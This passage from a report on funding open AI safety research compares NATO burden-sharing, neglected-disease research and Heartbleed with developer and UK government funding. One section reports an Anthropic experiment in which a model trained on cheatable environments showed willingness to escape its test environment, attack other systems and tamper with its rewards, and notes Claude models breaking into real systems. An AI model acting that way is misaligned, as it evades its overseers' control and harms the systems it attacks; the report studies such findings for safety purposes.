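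Two countries strongly affect the 1964 correlation. The United States had the largest economy and the highest spending rate, 9.0 percent. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but the second-highest rate, 7.7 percent, and was fighting an independence movement in Angola, which Olson and Zeckhauser give as an example of a purely national purpose. The correlation rises to about 0.73 without Portugal and falls to about 0.36 without the United States, which is too low to be statistically significant with 13 countries. The leading state clearly paid more than its share of income, but the evidence that larger economies generally spend at higher rates is weaker.

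Their test of NATO's shared infrastructure is more informative. The allies split the cost of common pipelines and supply depots by negotiated percentages, so a country that wanted another pipeline paid only part of its cost, whereas it paid the full cost of any soldiers or weapons it added. Olson and Zeckhauser expected the large allies to carry less of the infrastructure burden, and found a correlation of −0.54 between an ally's income and the percentage of income it contributed. The first three rows of the table follow from their data.

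| | US share of the allies' combined income | US share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Military budgets, 1960 | 63% | 74% |
| Shared infrastructure, 1960 | 63% | 37% |
| Military budgets, 1964 | 60% | 71% |
| Military budgets, 2025 | 52% | 59% |

The first two rows cover the same countries in the same year, so size cannot explain the difference between the rows. The negotiated percentages probably explain much of it, but the smaller allies also had private reasons to pay. The pipelines and depots were in continental Europe and eventually became the host country's property.

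Olson and Zeckhauser found a similar but looser pattern elsewhere. Among 97 members of the United Nations, those with larger economies tended to come closer to paying their assessed contributions, with a correlation of 0.40. For foreign aid, one dataset showed a correlation of 0.77 between a country's income and the share of it given as aid. Another, with only 12 countries, showed a correlation of 0.44, which was not statistically significant.

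These tests all measure an ally's size by its national income, which is only a rough guide to how much it values defence. Olson and Zeckhauser themselves say that if two allies had equal incomes, the one more worried about the enemy would pay a share of the cost larger than its share of the benefit.

Later economists, including Sandler, treated military spending as having both public and private benefits. A nuclear missile can deter an attack on any ally, but a division can't guard two borders at once. In 1967 NATO adopted a strategy that relied more on conventional forces, which gave smaller allies more reason to pay for their own troops. The link between an ally's size and its spending weakened in the following decades.

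In *The effect of alliance membership on national defense burdens, 1953–88*, Oneal and Whatley (1996) observe that most studies of NATO and the Warsaw Pact found that larger economies spent on defence at higher rates, but that researchers had rarely checked whether the same was true of countries outside alliances. If large countries spend at higher rates whether or not they have allies, the correlation is not evidence of free riding. National defence budgets also pay for much that has little to do with NATO, such as American forces in the Pacific.

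After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the allies pledged to spend 2 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) on defence. CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* counts three allies that met the target in 2014 and seven in 2022. By 2025, 28 of the 31 allies with armed forces met it, according to revised figures from ICDS (2026), an Estonian defence institute. Czechia, Slovenia and Albania fell short.

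The United States still pays more than its share of NATO defence spending, but the gap is smaller than in the 1960s. In 1964 it spent 9.0 percent of its GNP on defence, while the other allies together spent 5.6 percent. In 2025 it spent 3.19 percent of GDP, and the others spent 2.33 percent. The Brussels Times' *Big rise in defence spending by NATO members in 2025* puts the American share of allied GDP at 52 percent.

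The United States no longer spends the largest share of GDP, either. DW, the German broadcaster, lists six European allies that spent a larger share in 2025: Poland, Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia, Denmark and Norway. All except Denmark border Russia. Poland and the three Baltic states spent at least 3.5 percent, according to ICDS. The United States pays most in dollars because of its size, but what each ally has at stake better explains which ones spend the largest share of GDP.

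American spending fell slightly between 2024 and 2025, from $850 billion to $838 billion, and its share of the total fell from 64 to 59 percent. The European allies and Canada raised their spending by about a fifth, to $574 billion. The increase of roughly $90 billion was far more than they needed to replace the American cut. They had reason to fear Russia after its invasion of Ukraine, and the American government was pressing them to take over more of Europe's defence. ICDS expects them to spend about $634 billion in 2026.

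Olson and Zeckhauser allowed for this kind of response, pointing out that Britain kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 even as American mobilisation gave it more and more protection. When countries feel seriously threatened, they may want so much more defence that an ally's contribution no longer reduces their own.

Defence, unlike open safety research, is partly excludable. An alliance can refuse to admit a country, and a leading state can station its troops elsewhere or cast doubt on whether it would fight. A developer that has published a safety method cannot take it back from those who did not pay. Shortfalls are also easier to see in defence, because NATO reports each ally's spending under a common definition and AI safety has no equivalent.

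### Research on neglected diseases

Neglected diseases, such as leprosy and sleeping sickness, mainly affect people who cannot pay much for medicine. Devpolicy Blog's *A not-for-profit medicine development model to address global health inequities* (2026) reports that American regulators have approved more than 1,000 new drugs since 2008, but only 13 for neglected diseases, malaria or tuberculosis.

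The annual G-FINDER survey has tracked research spending on these diseases since 2007 and includes HIV, malaria and tuberculosis. Its report on 2023, Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025), gives a total of $4.17 billion for that year.

| Funder | Spending in 2023 ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States government | 1,968 | 47% |
| Gates Foundation | 775 | 19% |
| Drug companies | 619 | 15% |
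| Other high-income governments | 497 | 12% |
| Low- and middle-income governments | 113 | 3% |
| Wellcome, a British health foundation | about 109 | 3% |
| Other foundations | about 45 | 1% |
| International public bodies | 44 | 1% |

The American government and the Gates Foundation together paid 66 percent. Devex's *R&D for neglected diseases reliant on just two donors, G-FINDER report warns* reported in 2017 that the two donors had supplied two-thirds of the money for the previous ten years. Some diseases have a more even mix of funders. In 2024, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for 27 percent of malaria research, industry for 25 percent and the Gates Foundation for 24 percent, according to The Star's *Top funders for malaria related research and development globally* (2025).

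Even with two large funders, spending is still well below the efficient amount. Impact Global Health estimates that such research returns more than $400 in social value for every dollar spent. The organisation campaigns for more of this research, and its estimate is an average, so the next dollar may return less. Even so, the estimate would have to be very far off for current spending to be enough.

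The American government's contribution is large both in total and relative to the country's economy. It spent $7.07 per $100,000 of GDP, compared with $2.61 for Britain and $2.46 for India. A larger economy would not by itself produce a higher rate, and most of the people who suffer from these diseases live elsewhere, so values must be part of the explanation.

The United States also gets private returns. About 90 percent of the $71 billion that 44 high-income countries spent on global health research from 2007 to 2023 went to domestic universities, agencies and other institutions, according to Devex's *90% of rich countries' global health R&D goes to domestic institutions*. The American military funds research on diseases its soldiers might catch. The Gates Foundation has no comparable scientists or soldiers of its own to support, so it is a clearer example of an actor that pays because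 of its values.

The governments of poor countries had the most at stake but paid 3 percent of the funding, because willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as need. India supplied $89 million of their $113 million. Stakes do seem to influence drug companies. The large ones increased their spending on dengue by 68 percent in 2023, as the disease was spreading to new and sometimes richer places.

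When funders have different priorities, one may replace the money another withdraws without replacing the research. In 2023 the American government cut its spending by $120 million and the Gates Foundation increased its own by $125 million. But more than half of the American cut was in HIV research, while almost half of the foundation's increase went to tuberculosis, mainly for late-stage trials of one vaccine. The foundation's HIV spending rose by only $12 million. Spending on all the diseases together fell by just $29 million, but funding for HIV research fell by $143 million to a record low, partly because companies also withdrew.

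Spending fell by nearly $97 million more in 2024, the third annual decline in a row, according to PATH's *Health R&D financing in Africa* (2026). Swissinfo's *Swiss non-profit drugmakers team up as funding shrinks* reports that companies' spending also fell, from $824 million in 2018 to $623 million in 2024.

In 2025 the United States made much deeper cuts to global health. DNDi, a non-profit drug developer, reported that some other countries cut their own health and research budgets further instead of filling the gap. Aid for health programmes, which pay for treatment and prevention, fell by 21 percent that year, driven largely by a 67 percent drop in American money, according to Think Global Health (2025). Human Rights Watch's *Donor Nation Cuts to Global Health Financing Affect Millions* (2026) reports that the United States also lowered its pledge to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis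 and Malaria from $6 billion to $4.6 billion. Nine of the fund's ten leading donors reduced their pledges. Norway, the exception, added about $2.5 million.

When the leader gave less, many other contributors also gave less, though in the simple model of separate funding they would have given more. They may have acted like the conditional co-operators in public-goods experiments, who cut back when others do. Or they may have had other reasons, since many of the same governments were raising their defence budgets that year. The pledges don't show which explanation is right.

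The contrast with NATO suggests that what happens after a leading funder retreats depends partly on what the others have at stake. A European government that spends too little on defence endangers its own citizens, while one that spends too little on malaria mostly endangers people in other countries. A field whose leading funder pays because of its values, rather than out of self-interest, may therefore have trouble replacing that funder, even when other rich actors could afford to step in.

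The comparison with safety research is limited because a company can patent a drug and exclude people who don't pay. This can be very profitable where patients or their insurers have money. Swissinfo reports that DNDi's hepatitis C drug initially sold for less than $300 in Malaysia, while a patented drug for the same disease cost $11,000. Neglected diseases lack funding because the patients are too poor to make a patent on a treatment worth much. By contrast, many users of safety research are rich companies, but they can use a published method without paying.

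AI safety research leaves more room for small funders than drug development does, except for experiments that need the largest models. Impact Global Health cites an estimate that clinical trials account for 68 percent of the cost of bringing a new product to market. A safety researcher can often test an idea on a small model in weeks.

### Heartbleed and the Core Infrastructure Initiative

OpenSSL is free software that encrypts internet traffic. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from servers' memory. Some of the world's largest technology companies relied on OpenSSL, yet TechRadar's *Tech giants spend big to avoid another Heartbleed* reported that the project had received only about $2,000 a year in donations. eWeek's *Linux Foundation's CII Funds Efforts to Prevent the Next Heartbleed* (2014) named this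 lack of money as one possible cause of the flaw.

Less than three weeks later, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit consortium that supports open-source projects, announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Twelve companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Facebook, promised $3.6 million over three years, according to CRN's *Heartbleed Prompts Open Source Donation From Cisco, Other Tech Giants*. A thirteenth company raised this to $3.9 million, and five more brought it to $5.4 million by the end of May.

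Each company promised at least $100,000 a year. Rackspace, a web-hosting company, made the same minimum pledge as Google, which was many times its size. The minimum pledges therefore took a larger share of revenue from smaller companies, the opposite of what Olson predicted. The companies could easily agree on a common minimum because the amount was trivial for all of them.

The low cost makes the earlier neglect harder to explain. Any one of the large companies could have paid for OpenSSL's upkeep alone, and a serious flaw could have cost that company far more. In Olson's terms they were probably a privileged group, yet for years none of them paid. They may have failed to notice how little money the project had, rather than waited for one another to pay.

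Jim Zemlin, the Linux Foundation's executive director, said most companies agreed to pay before he had finished asking. In an interview reproduced by MacSurfer, he added, "We should have done this three years ago to be honest." The companies were willing to pay once a crisis had shown them the risk and someone had organised a collection. Governments were similarly slow to pay for smallpox eradication when they did not understand how much it would save them.

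A commercial stake in internet security best explains who joined. Most of the founding backers sold computers, software or online services that depended on secure connections. Cisco, one of the founders, described itself as a user of open-source software as well as a contributor, and called security technologies a fundamental part of the internet's infrastructure. Concern for the public may also have played some part.

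The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers, according to domain-b's *Open SSL Project receives funding from the new Core Infrastructure Initiative* (2014), and for a security audit of the software (Linux Foundation, 2014). In June 2015, when the initiative had more than 20 founding companies, the Linux Foundation announced nearly $500,000 for three more projects (Linux Foundation, 2015). In 2020 the Linux Foundation merged the initiative into a broader body, the Open Source Security Foundation. This is good evidence that the companies could share the cost, but not that they paid enough, since the first $5.4 million came to only $1.8 million a year across all the projects.

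No single company led the initiative, so it offers no evidence of what happens when a leader reduces its funding. With 18 equal backers, each would supply less than 6 percent of the money, so the others could easily have covered a departure. The initiative probably depended more on the Linux Foundation, which had brought the companies together and managed the programme.

AI safety research is harder to fund this way. The companies that relied on OpenSSL had paying customers to protect, and none of them could gain much by keeping a better version to itself, whereas an AI developer might benefit from keeping a safety method private. They also knew what their money would buy, because programmers already knew how to maintain and audit such software. Much safety research has no assured result, and two more salaries would not pay for experiments on the largest models. The companies also paid only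 after a public failure, which many of them could repair with a software update. An AI accident serious enough to prompt the same response might be much harder to repair.

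## How frontier developers fund open safety work

Frontier developers support open safety work mainly by paying their own researchers and publishing some of the findings. They rarely say what this costs, whereas the companies behind the Core Infrastructure Initiative announced how much cash they had pledged. Frontier developers also give outside researchers cash, computing power and staff time. Adding these contributions together would be misleading, because a company may value its computing power far above what it costs to supply.

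### In-house research at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development during the week of 13 to 20 July. For research led by AI agents, the share was 12 percent. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of safety work.

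Anthropic called these figures conservative. Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the company classified computing power as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. A method like Constitutional AI, which made models both more helpful and less harmful, might therefore not count as safety work. If another 10 percent of research computing served both purposes equally, counting it as safety work would raise safety's share from 6 to 16 percent.

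Anthropic wants other developers to publish similar measurements, though it acknowledges there is no standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The company says it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. There appear to be no comparable figures for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or xAI, or for Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

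The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic's draft share prospectus gave no amount for safety research. The draft said that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts Anthropic's spending on computing for training, research and internal use at $5.93 billion or more in the first half of 2026. As a rough estimate, if 6 percent of that went to safety, the cost was about $356 million, or 2.2 percent of the company's $16.3 billion revenue and about 4 percent of all its computing costs. The 4 percent figure is close to the 5 percent that Gan assumed in the model of competing developers.

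This estimate could be wrong in either direction. One week in July may not be typical, and the $5.93 billion includes the staff's everyday use of Claude. The estimate also leaves out salaries, which probably matter more in safety research than in training large models. And it covers all of Anthropic's safety research, including work the company never publishes, so spending on open safety work could be much lower.

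Staff numbers are less informative. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, but that total does not separate out safety researchers. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the prospectus plays down how much the company is willing to sacrifice for safety, which would not be surprising in a document written for investors.

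Some of what Anthropic spends on safety produces little that others can use. In spring 2026 it temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, as it explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. The public may be safer for both decisions, but neither gave other developers a new method or tool.

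The same Anthropic post does contain open safety work. It sets out rules for outside organisations that test models with reduced safeguards. For example, a tester should normally cut the model off from the internet, and should ask the model to try to escape the test environment before the real test begins. Anyone can adopt these rules without paying Anthropic.

The post also describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers trained a model on 80 of the company's own environments. In each one, a model could cheat by earning rewards without doing the assigned task. In simulations, the trained model was willing to break out of its test environment, attack other systems and tamper with its own rewards. None of the publicly available Claude models the researchers tested misbehaved to the same degree. Other developers can use this result to decide how carefully to check their own training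 environments.

The experiment partly contradicts the prediction that companies avoid research that might embarrass them, since the faulty environments were Anthropic's own. But Anthropic published it a month after admitting that Claude models had broken into real computer systems, and by then withholding the findings might have harmed its reputation more than publishing them did.

### What companies publish

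Publication counts make it possible to compare several developers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, covers 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. With the help of an OpenAI model, the researchers classified 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

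The table gives each company's output on generative AI as a whole, including work unrelated to safety.

| Company | Citations per paper | Papers | Total citations (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 278 | 64 | 17.7 |
| Meta | 196 | 64 | 12.6 |
| Anthropic | 131 | 62 | 8.1 |
| Google DeepMind | 72 | 969 | 69.5 |
| Microsoft | 32 | 369 | 12.0 |

Safety and reliability made up 16 percent of the companies' papers (about 240) and 12 percent of the universities' (about 430). Google DeepMind published more safety and reliability papers than any single university. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for their safety work than any university did.

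Citations are an imperfect measure of a contribution to safety, because many may come from researchers who use an alignment method to build a more helpful product. Strauss and colleagues also did not collect papers from Meta's website, so they probably undercount its work. They seem to have missed an OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations, and they did not cover Amazon, xAI or the Chinese developers.

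At the beginning of December 2026, Anthropic's *Research* page listed 50 posts on alignment, 39 by the team that stress-tests its models, 35 on interpretability and 30 on effects on society. These counts are more recent than those in the table but not comparable with them, because a post may be much shorter than a paper.

The companies' safety research concentrates on aligning and testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for work on risks that arise once people use a model, such as misinformation, bad medical advice and manipulation. Only 4 percent of the companies' generative AI papers touched on these subjects. After dividing credit among authors, the researchers counted nine company papers on medicine, eight on misinformation and six on behavioural problems such as persuasion and sycophancy. They found none on addiction to chatbots or relationships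 with them. In the whole database, only four papers dealt with moderation and filtering, although many products rely on both.

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a concern about existential risk that directs attention to the model instead of its uses. The commercial explanation is plausible because studying harm to customers carries legal risk. But the universities, which had no product to protect, devoted only 6 percent of their papers to the same subjects. A lack of data may be the larger obstacle for universities, because developers rarely share records of how people use their systems.

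A company may also do such research without publishing it. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that both companies and universities published less in 2024 than in 2023. The fall was especially steep at Google DeepMind, which may be holding back papers for competitive reasons. The figures are therefore better evidence of how much companies publish than of how much they know.

Developers could help fill this gap without paying for the research. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved academics limited samples of usage records and accredited auditors deeper access, with legal protection for companies that take part. They expect the technical cost to be small. The legal protection may matter more, because the records a company shares could be used as evidence in lawsuits against it.

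Some developers also release open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and DeepSeek's models, which researchers can examine and retrain. These releases are valuable for safety research, but they are hard to count as safety funding. Developers release models for many reasons, and anyone who downloads one can also try to remove its safeguards.

### Grants and pooled funds

The best-known joint fund, the AI Safety Fund, is also one of the smallest. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set it up in October 2023 with a promise of at least $10 million. Some of the money came from backers other than the four companies. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the science funder Schmidt Sciences, the investor Jaan Tallinn and two foundations, but does not include the amount each gave.

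The fund has made two rounds of grants. Its last open call closed in January 2025, and it announced its most recent grantees that December. By November 2026 it had announced no grantees for the year, and Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) concludes that the fund appears to be winding down. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, the remaining money will go to narrowly defined projects on urgent problems.

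A newer programme funds research on accidents involving AI agents from different developers. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* announced a call for proposals worth up to $10 million. Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, a British government research agency, are joint funders, and Google's charitable arm, Google.org, supports the call. Independent researchers and institutions could apply for up to $300,000 or up to $1 million, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. Applications closed in August, and the funders had not named any winners by 1 November.

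*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* predicted that companies would neglect this subject. Google DeepMind's funding call shows that at least one developer is willing to help pay for it, although the company found partners to share the cost of research that would also benefit its rivals.

Mercor, a company that supplies human experts to AI developers, committed $5 million to safety research in September 2026. The money can pay for researchers' hours, the use of commercial models, conference costs and the time of experts from Mercor's platform. Applicants must be in the United States or Britain, and the awards go to their institutions. Mercor does not say how much of the $5 million will be cash.

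OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also back the Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute. Manifund lists no safety grant programme run by Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer. This is only weak evidence that they give nothing, because its list also leaves out the fellowships at Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Fellowships, credits and computing power

Developers have more control over fellowships than over grants, and fellowships also let them try out possible recruits. Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* reports a stipend of $3,850 a week in the United States, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. Over the four-month fellowship, that would come to roughly $66,000 in cash and $60,000 for computing. Fellows also get advice from Anthropic's researchers. Some of the places are for work on reinforcement learning, computing systems or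 economics, so the programme is not entirely devoted to safety.

The first OpenAI Safety Fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. OpenAI provides a monthly stipend, computing support and mentors, but no access to its internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*. Each fellow must produce something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. The announced terms do not include a total budget.

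Other companies offer only computing power. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab offered grants of up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, its service for adapting models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The company had recently released two open-weight models and wants research on the safety of such models. It suggests, for example, developing safeguards that survive when someone retrains a model to remove them.

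The largest pledge comes from Nvidia, which makes AI chips. In October 2026 it promised Britain computing resources that it valued at $250 million, or $50 million a year for five years, to help researchers test AI agents and strengthen their safeguards. Some of these resources may also support capability research. CNA reports that one recipient, an Oxford project called BOLD, is developing ways for AI systems to learn, adapt and work alongside people.

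The table keeps the different kinds of support apart.

| Programme | Cash | Computing power | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | $10 million or more since 2023, partly from philanthropy | None announced | None announced |
| Multi-agent call | Up to $10 million from all funders | None announced | None announced |
| Mercor | Part of $5 million | Part of the $5 million | Part of the $5 million |
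| Anthropic fellowship, per US fellow | About $66,000 | About $60,000 | Mentoring |
| OpenAI fellowship | Stipend, total undisclosed | Credits, total undisclosed | Mentoring |
| Thinking Machines | None | Up to $50,000 per grant | None announced |
| Nvidia | None announced | $250 million over five years | None announced |

A dollar of credits may cost a company much less than a dollar. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of every dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after paying to serve its customers. At that rate, supplying $50,000 of credits would cost Anthropic about $7,500. But Anthropic also says its customers want more computing power than it has. When a company has no spare capacity, credits replace paid use, so $50,000 of credits costs it close to $50,000 in lost sales. Thinking Machines and Nvidia may have quite different costs.

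Credits are also less useful to researchers than cash, because they can't pay salaries and they tie a project to one supplier's models or machines. But they may be almost as useful as cash for an experiment that needs a lot of computing power.

### Does the richest developer give the most?

Nobody can rank the developers by their total support for open safety work, because too few of them disclose it. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all have much higher revenue than Anthropic or OpenAI, but no public figure shows how much they spend on safety research. Nvidia has made the largest known pledge to outside researchers, but it sells chips to frontier developers and is not usually considered one.

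Publication data suggest that a company's size matters less for the influence of its safety research than for the number of papers it publishes. Google DeepMind, part of one of the richest companies, published the most safety papers. Anthropic had revenue of $41 million in 2023, yet it was among the three companies with the most safety citations, and Microsoft was not. Relative to its size, Anthropic contributed far more during those years than its larger competitors.

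This fits the case of an actor with less wealth but a stronger preference for research. Anthropic also had more to gain, however, so the fit does not show that it was more altruistic. According to Strauss and colleagues, applied alignment research helped bring Anthropic, OpenAI and their products to prominence. In Cornes and Sandler's model, a large private return could have led to the same papers without special concern for the public.

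Joint giving to outsiders has not grown as fast as the companies have. When the AI Safety Fund started, $10 million was about a quarter of Anthropic's annual revenue. *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (Mint) puts the company's revenue at $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about $10 million every two hours. By mid-2026, Anthropic had annualised revenue of $65 billion and OpenAI of more than $40 billion, according to a Financial Times report quoted by Willison (2026). About 0.01 percent of their combined revenue would have paid for a new fund of the same size every year.

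These companies can make larger commitments. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has committed $200 million to work with governments on AI's effects on the economy and society. That is 20 times the original size of the AI Safety Fund, although most of this work would probably not count as safety research.

Anthropic has also issued about 847 million shares to a subsidiary set up for public benefit. At the $74 a share assumed in the prospectus, the shares would be worth about $63 billion. Even a small part of this could greatly increase funding for open safety work, but the subsidiary could support many other causes instead. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, is in a similar position.

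### Influence over outside research

Researchers who depend on a developer's money or models may avoid questions the developer would dislike. Strauss and colleagues, who are especially concerned about access, write that universities working with AI companies usually get very limited data and need the company's approval to publish. If so, a company could influence the published record by approving some studies and blocking others.

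Funders influence what researchers study. In its first round, the AI Safety Fund invited selected researchers to apply, and the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* says that it would fund research only on deployed versions of certain models, which ruled out unreleased ones. The multi-agent call, reproduced in Technion's *Schmidt Sciences* (2026), cites a Google DeepMind paper as one of three that inspired it. Mercor will not fund startups that sell AI training data, which probably excludes some of its competitors.

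None of this is necessarily improper. Every funder has to choose what to support, and a developer may know about problems that outsiders have not yet seen. The AI Safety Fund's first grants also paid researchers to look for dangers in commercial models, and the results could have embarrassed the companies that financed the grants.

The companies' main reply to the charge of influence is that their programmes support independent work. The Forum says the AI Safety Fund exists to enable independent research and standardised testing by third parties. The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, ran the fund at first. The Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, so the companies' own association now manages the money. This removes a safeguard against the companies choosing the projects, though it does not prove that they do.

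The multi-agent call has stronger protection because its other funders include a government agency and a foundation, neither of which sells AI models. Thinking Machines says its list of topics is deliberately incomplete and invites other proposals. OpenAI's fellows have no access to its internal systems, which limits what they can study but also means the company has fewer secrets to protect when they publish.

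There is some evidence that universities have kept their own priorities. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little joint authorship between companies and universities, and found that universities continued to study ethics and bias after companies had largely stopped. But their data end in March 2025, before several of these programmes began.

Companies may influence researchers more through jobs than through grants. Researchers often move between universities and AI companies, and a fellow who hopes to be hired has a reason not to offend the sponsor. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's earlier fellows produced a paper or other public output, but that figure leaves out any projects they decided not to propose.

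The Astralis Foundation, which supports AI safety work in Europe and Asia, accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. This policy makes it easier for its grantees to criticise developers, but it rules out some of the donors with the most money and the closest knowledge of the technology.

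## How governments fund open safety work

Governments don't sell AI products, so they can fund research that might embarrass a developer or help its rivals. Some of the money goes to outside researchers as grants, and they usually publish their findings. The rest funds state bodies that test AI models and may keep the results confidential. A country can therefore spend a lot on AI safety while adding little to open safety work.

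### The Alignment Project

The most prominent public fund is the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million. It pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under control. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

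| | Backers at the launch | Joined by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies and research institutes | AI Security Institute, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), ARIA, Canadian AI Safety Institute, CIFAR (Canada) | Australian AI Safety Institute |
| Companies | Anthropic, Amazon Web Services | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Philanthropies and investment funds | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

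OpenAI's gift makes up about 21 percent of the total. The other £21.4 million came from 15 backers. Manifund notes that the amounts given by individual backers, such as Anthropic and Microsoft, are not public, so the British government may have paid most of the cost or less than half. The government organised the fund, much as the Linux Foundation organised the Core Infrastructure Initiative after Heartbleed.

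In the simple model of separate funding, a new donor's money replaces what others would have given. The fund's announced total rose by £12 million in seven months, which looks more like conditional co-operation than crowding out. But nobody outside the fund can tell whether the British government would have added more if OpenAI had not contributed.

Researchers at any university, start-up, non-profit or independent team in the world could apply. The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* (2025) describes two stages. Applicants first submitted a short proposal, which the institute judged on its relevance, feasibility, originality and practical use, and on the team's ability to deliver it. Shortlisted applicants then spent four weeks improving their plans with an expert sponsor, before a panel independent of the sponsors assessed the full applications.

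The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or roughly one in 13 applications. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. Some recipients also get cloud computing, advice from the institute's researchers or private investment. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after a team has reported on its milestones, which could be difficult for a small group without savings.

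The rules also allow each backer to score applications by its own criteria, so an AI company may be able to direct its money towards research it likes, although the independent panel limits this influence. Overlaps between advisers and grant recipients are hard to avoid in such a small field. For example, Yoshua Bengio sits on the fund's advisory board, and LawZero, a non-profit he founded, received a grant.

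LawZero is building a system called Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. It trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of deception or hidden aims. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are applying the theory of incentives to the control of AI systems. Companies have little commercial reason to fund exploratory work like this. A third project, at Stanford, aims to make the outcome of training more predictable. It will also test whether the method makes training faster and improves performance, which would advance capabilities as well as safety.

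DSIT, the British science ministry, said in its press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the 60 projects were in eight countries, and promised a second round in summer 2026. There was no second round that summer. In August the AI Security Institute wrote on its *The Alignment Project* page that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A pooled fund may be harder to repeat than to start, since each backer has to decide again whether to pay.

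### The institute's budget and ARIA

The AI Security Institute costs more each year than the whole Alignment Project. DSIT (2025) gave it £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year from then until 2029/30 to "maintain current operations", which was a cut after inflation. But in October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute, without giving a period. If the institute spends this evenly over the three years from April 2027, its budget will rise to about £100 million a year.

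Only part of this budget funds open safety work. The institute gives away tools such as Inspect and publishes research, but it also tests unreleased models, and some results may go only to a developer or a ministry. The budget probably also includes the institute's own contribution to the Alignment Project, so adding the two would count some money twice.

The AI Security Institute has also made smaller grants. Its *Strengthening AI Resilience* lists 20 projects on protecting infrastructure and public systems from AI risks, with up to £200,000 for each. A later Challenge Fund offered £5 million in grants, also up to £200,000 each, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

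Britain's largest programme of outside research is Safeguarded AI, run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that backs ambitious and uncertain projects. ARIA's *Funded projects* puts the programme's funding at £59 million. Teams at Oxford, Edinburgh, York and other universities, and some independent researchers, are developing a mathematical language for describing a system, its surroundings and the safety conditions it must meet. Other software could then produce a "proof certificate", an argument that the system meets those conditions, which a computer can check quickly. The programme now focuses on using AI agents to verify critical software and machinery.

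The proof holds only if the description of the surroundings is accurate, and an accurate description will be easier to write for a power grid than for a chatbot. A public agency is a natural funder because the method is a best-effort good with an uncertain result and large early costs.

These sums are still modest by the standards of British science. UKRI, the main public funder of research, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, or £400 million a year. The institute's planned £60 million is 15 percent of that annual amount.

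### The United States

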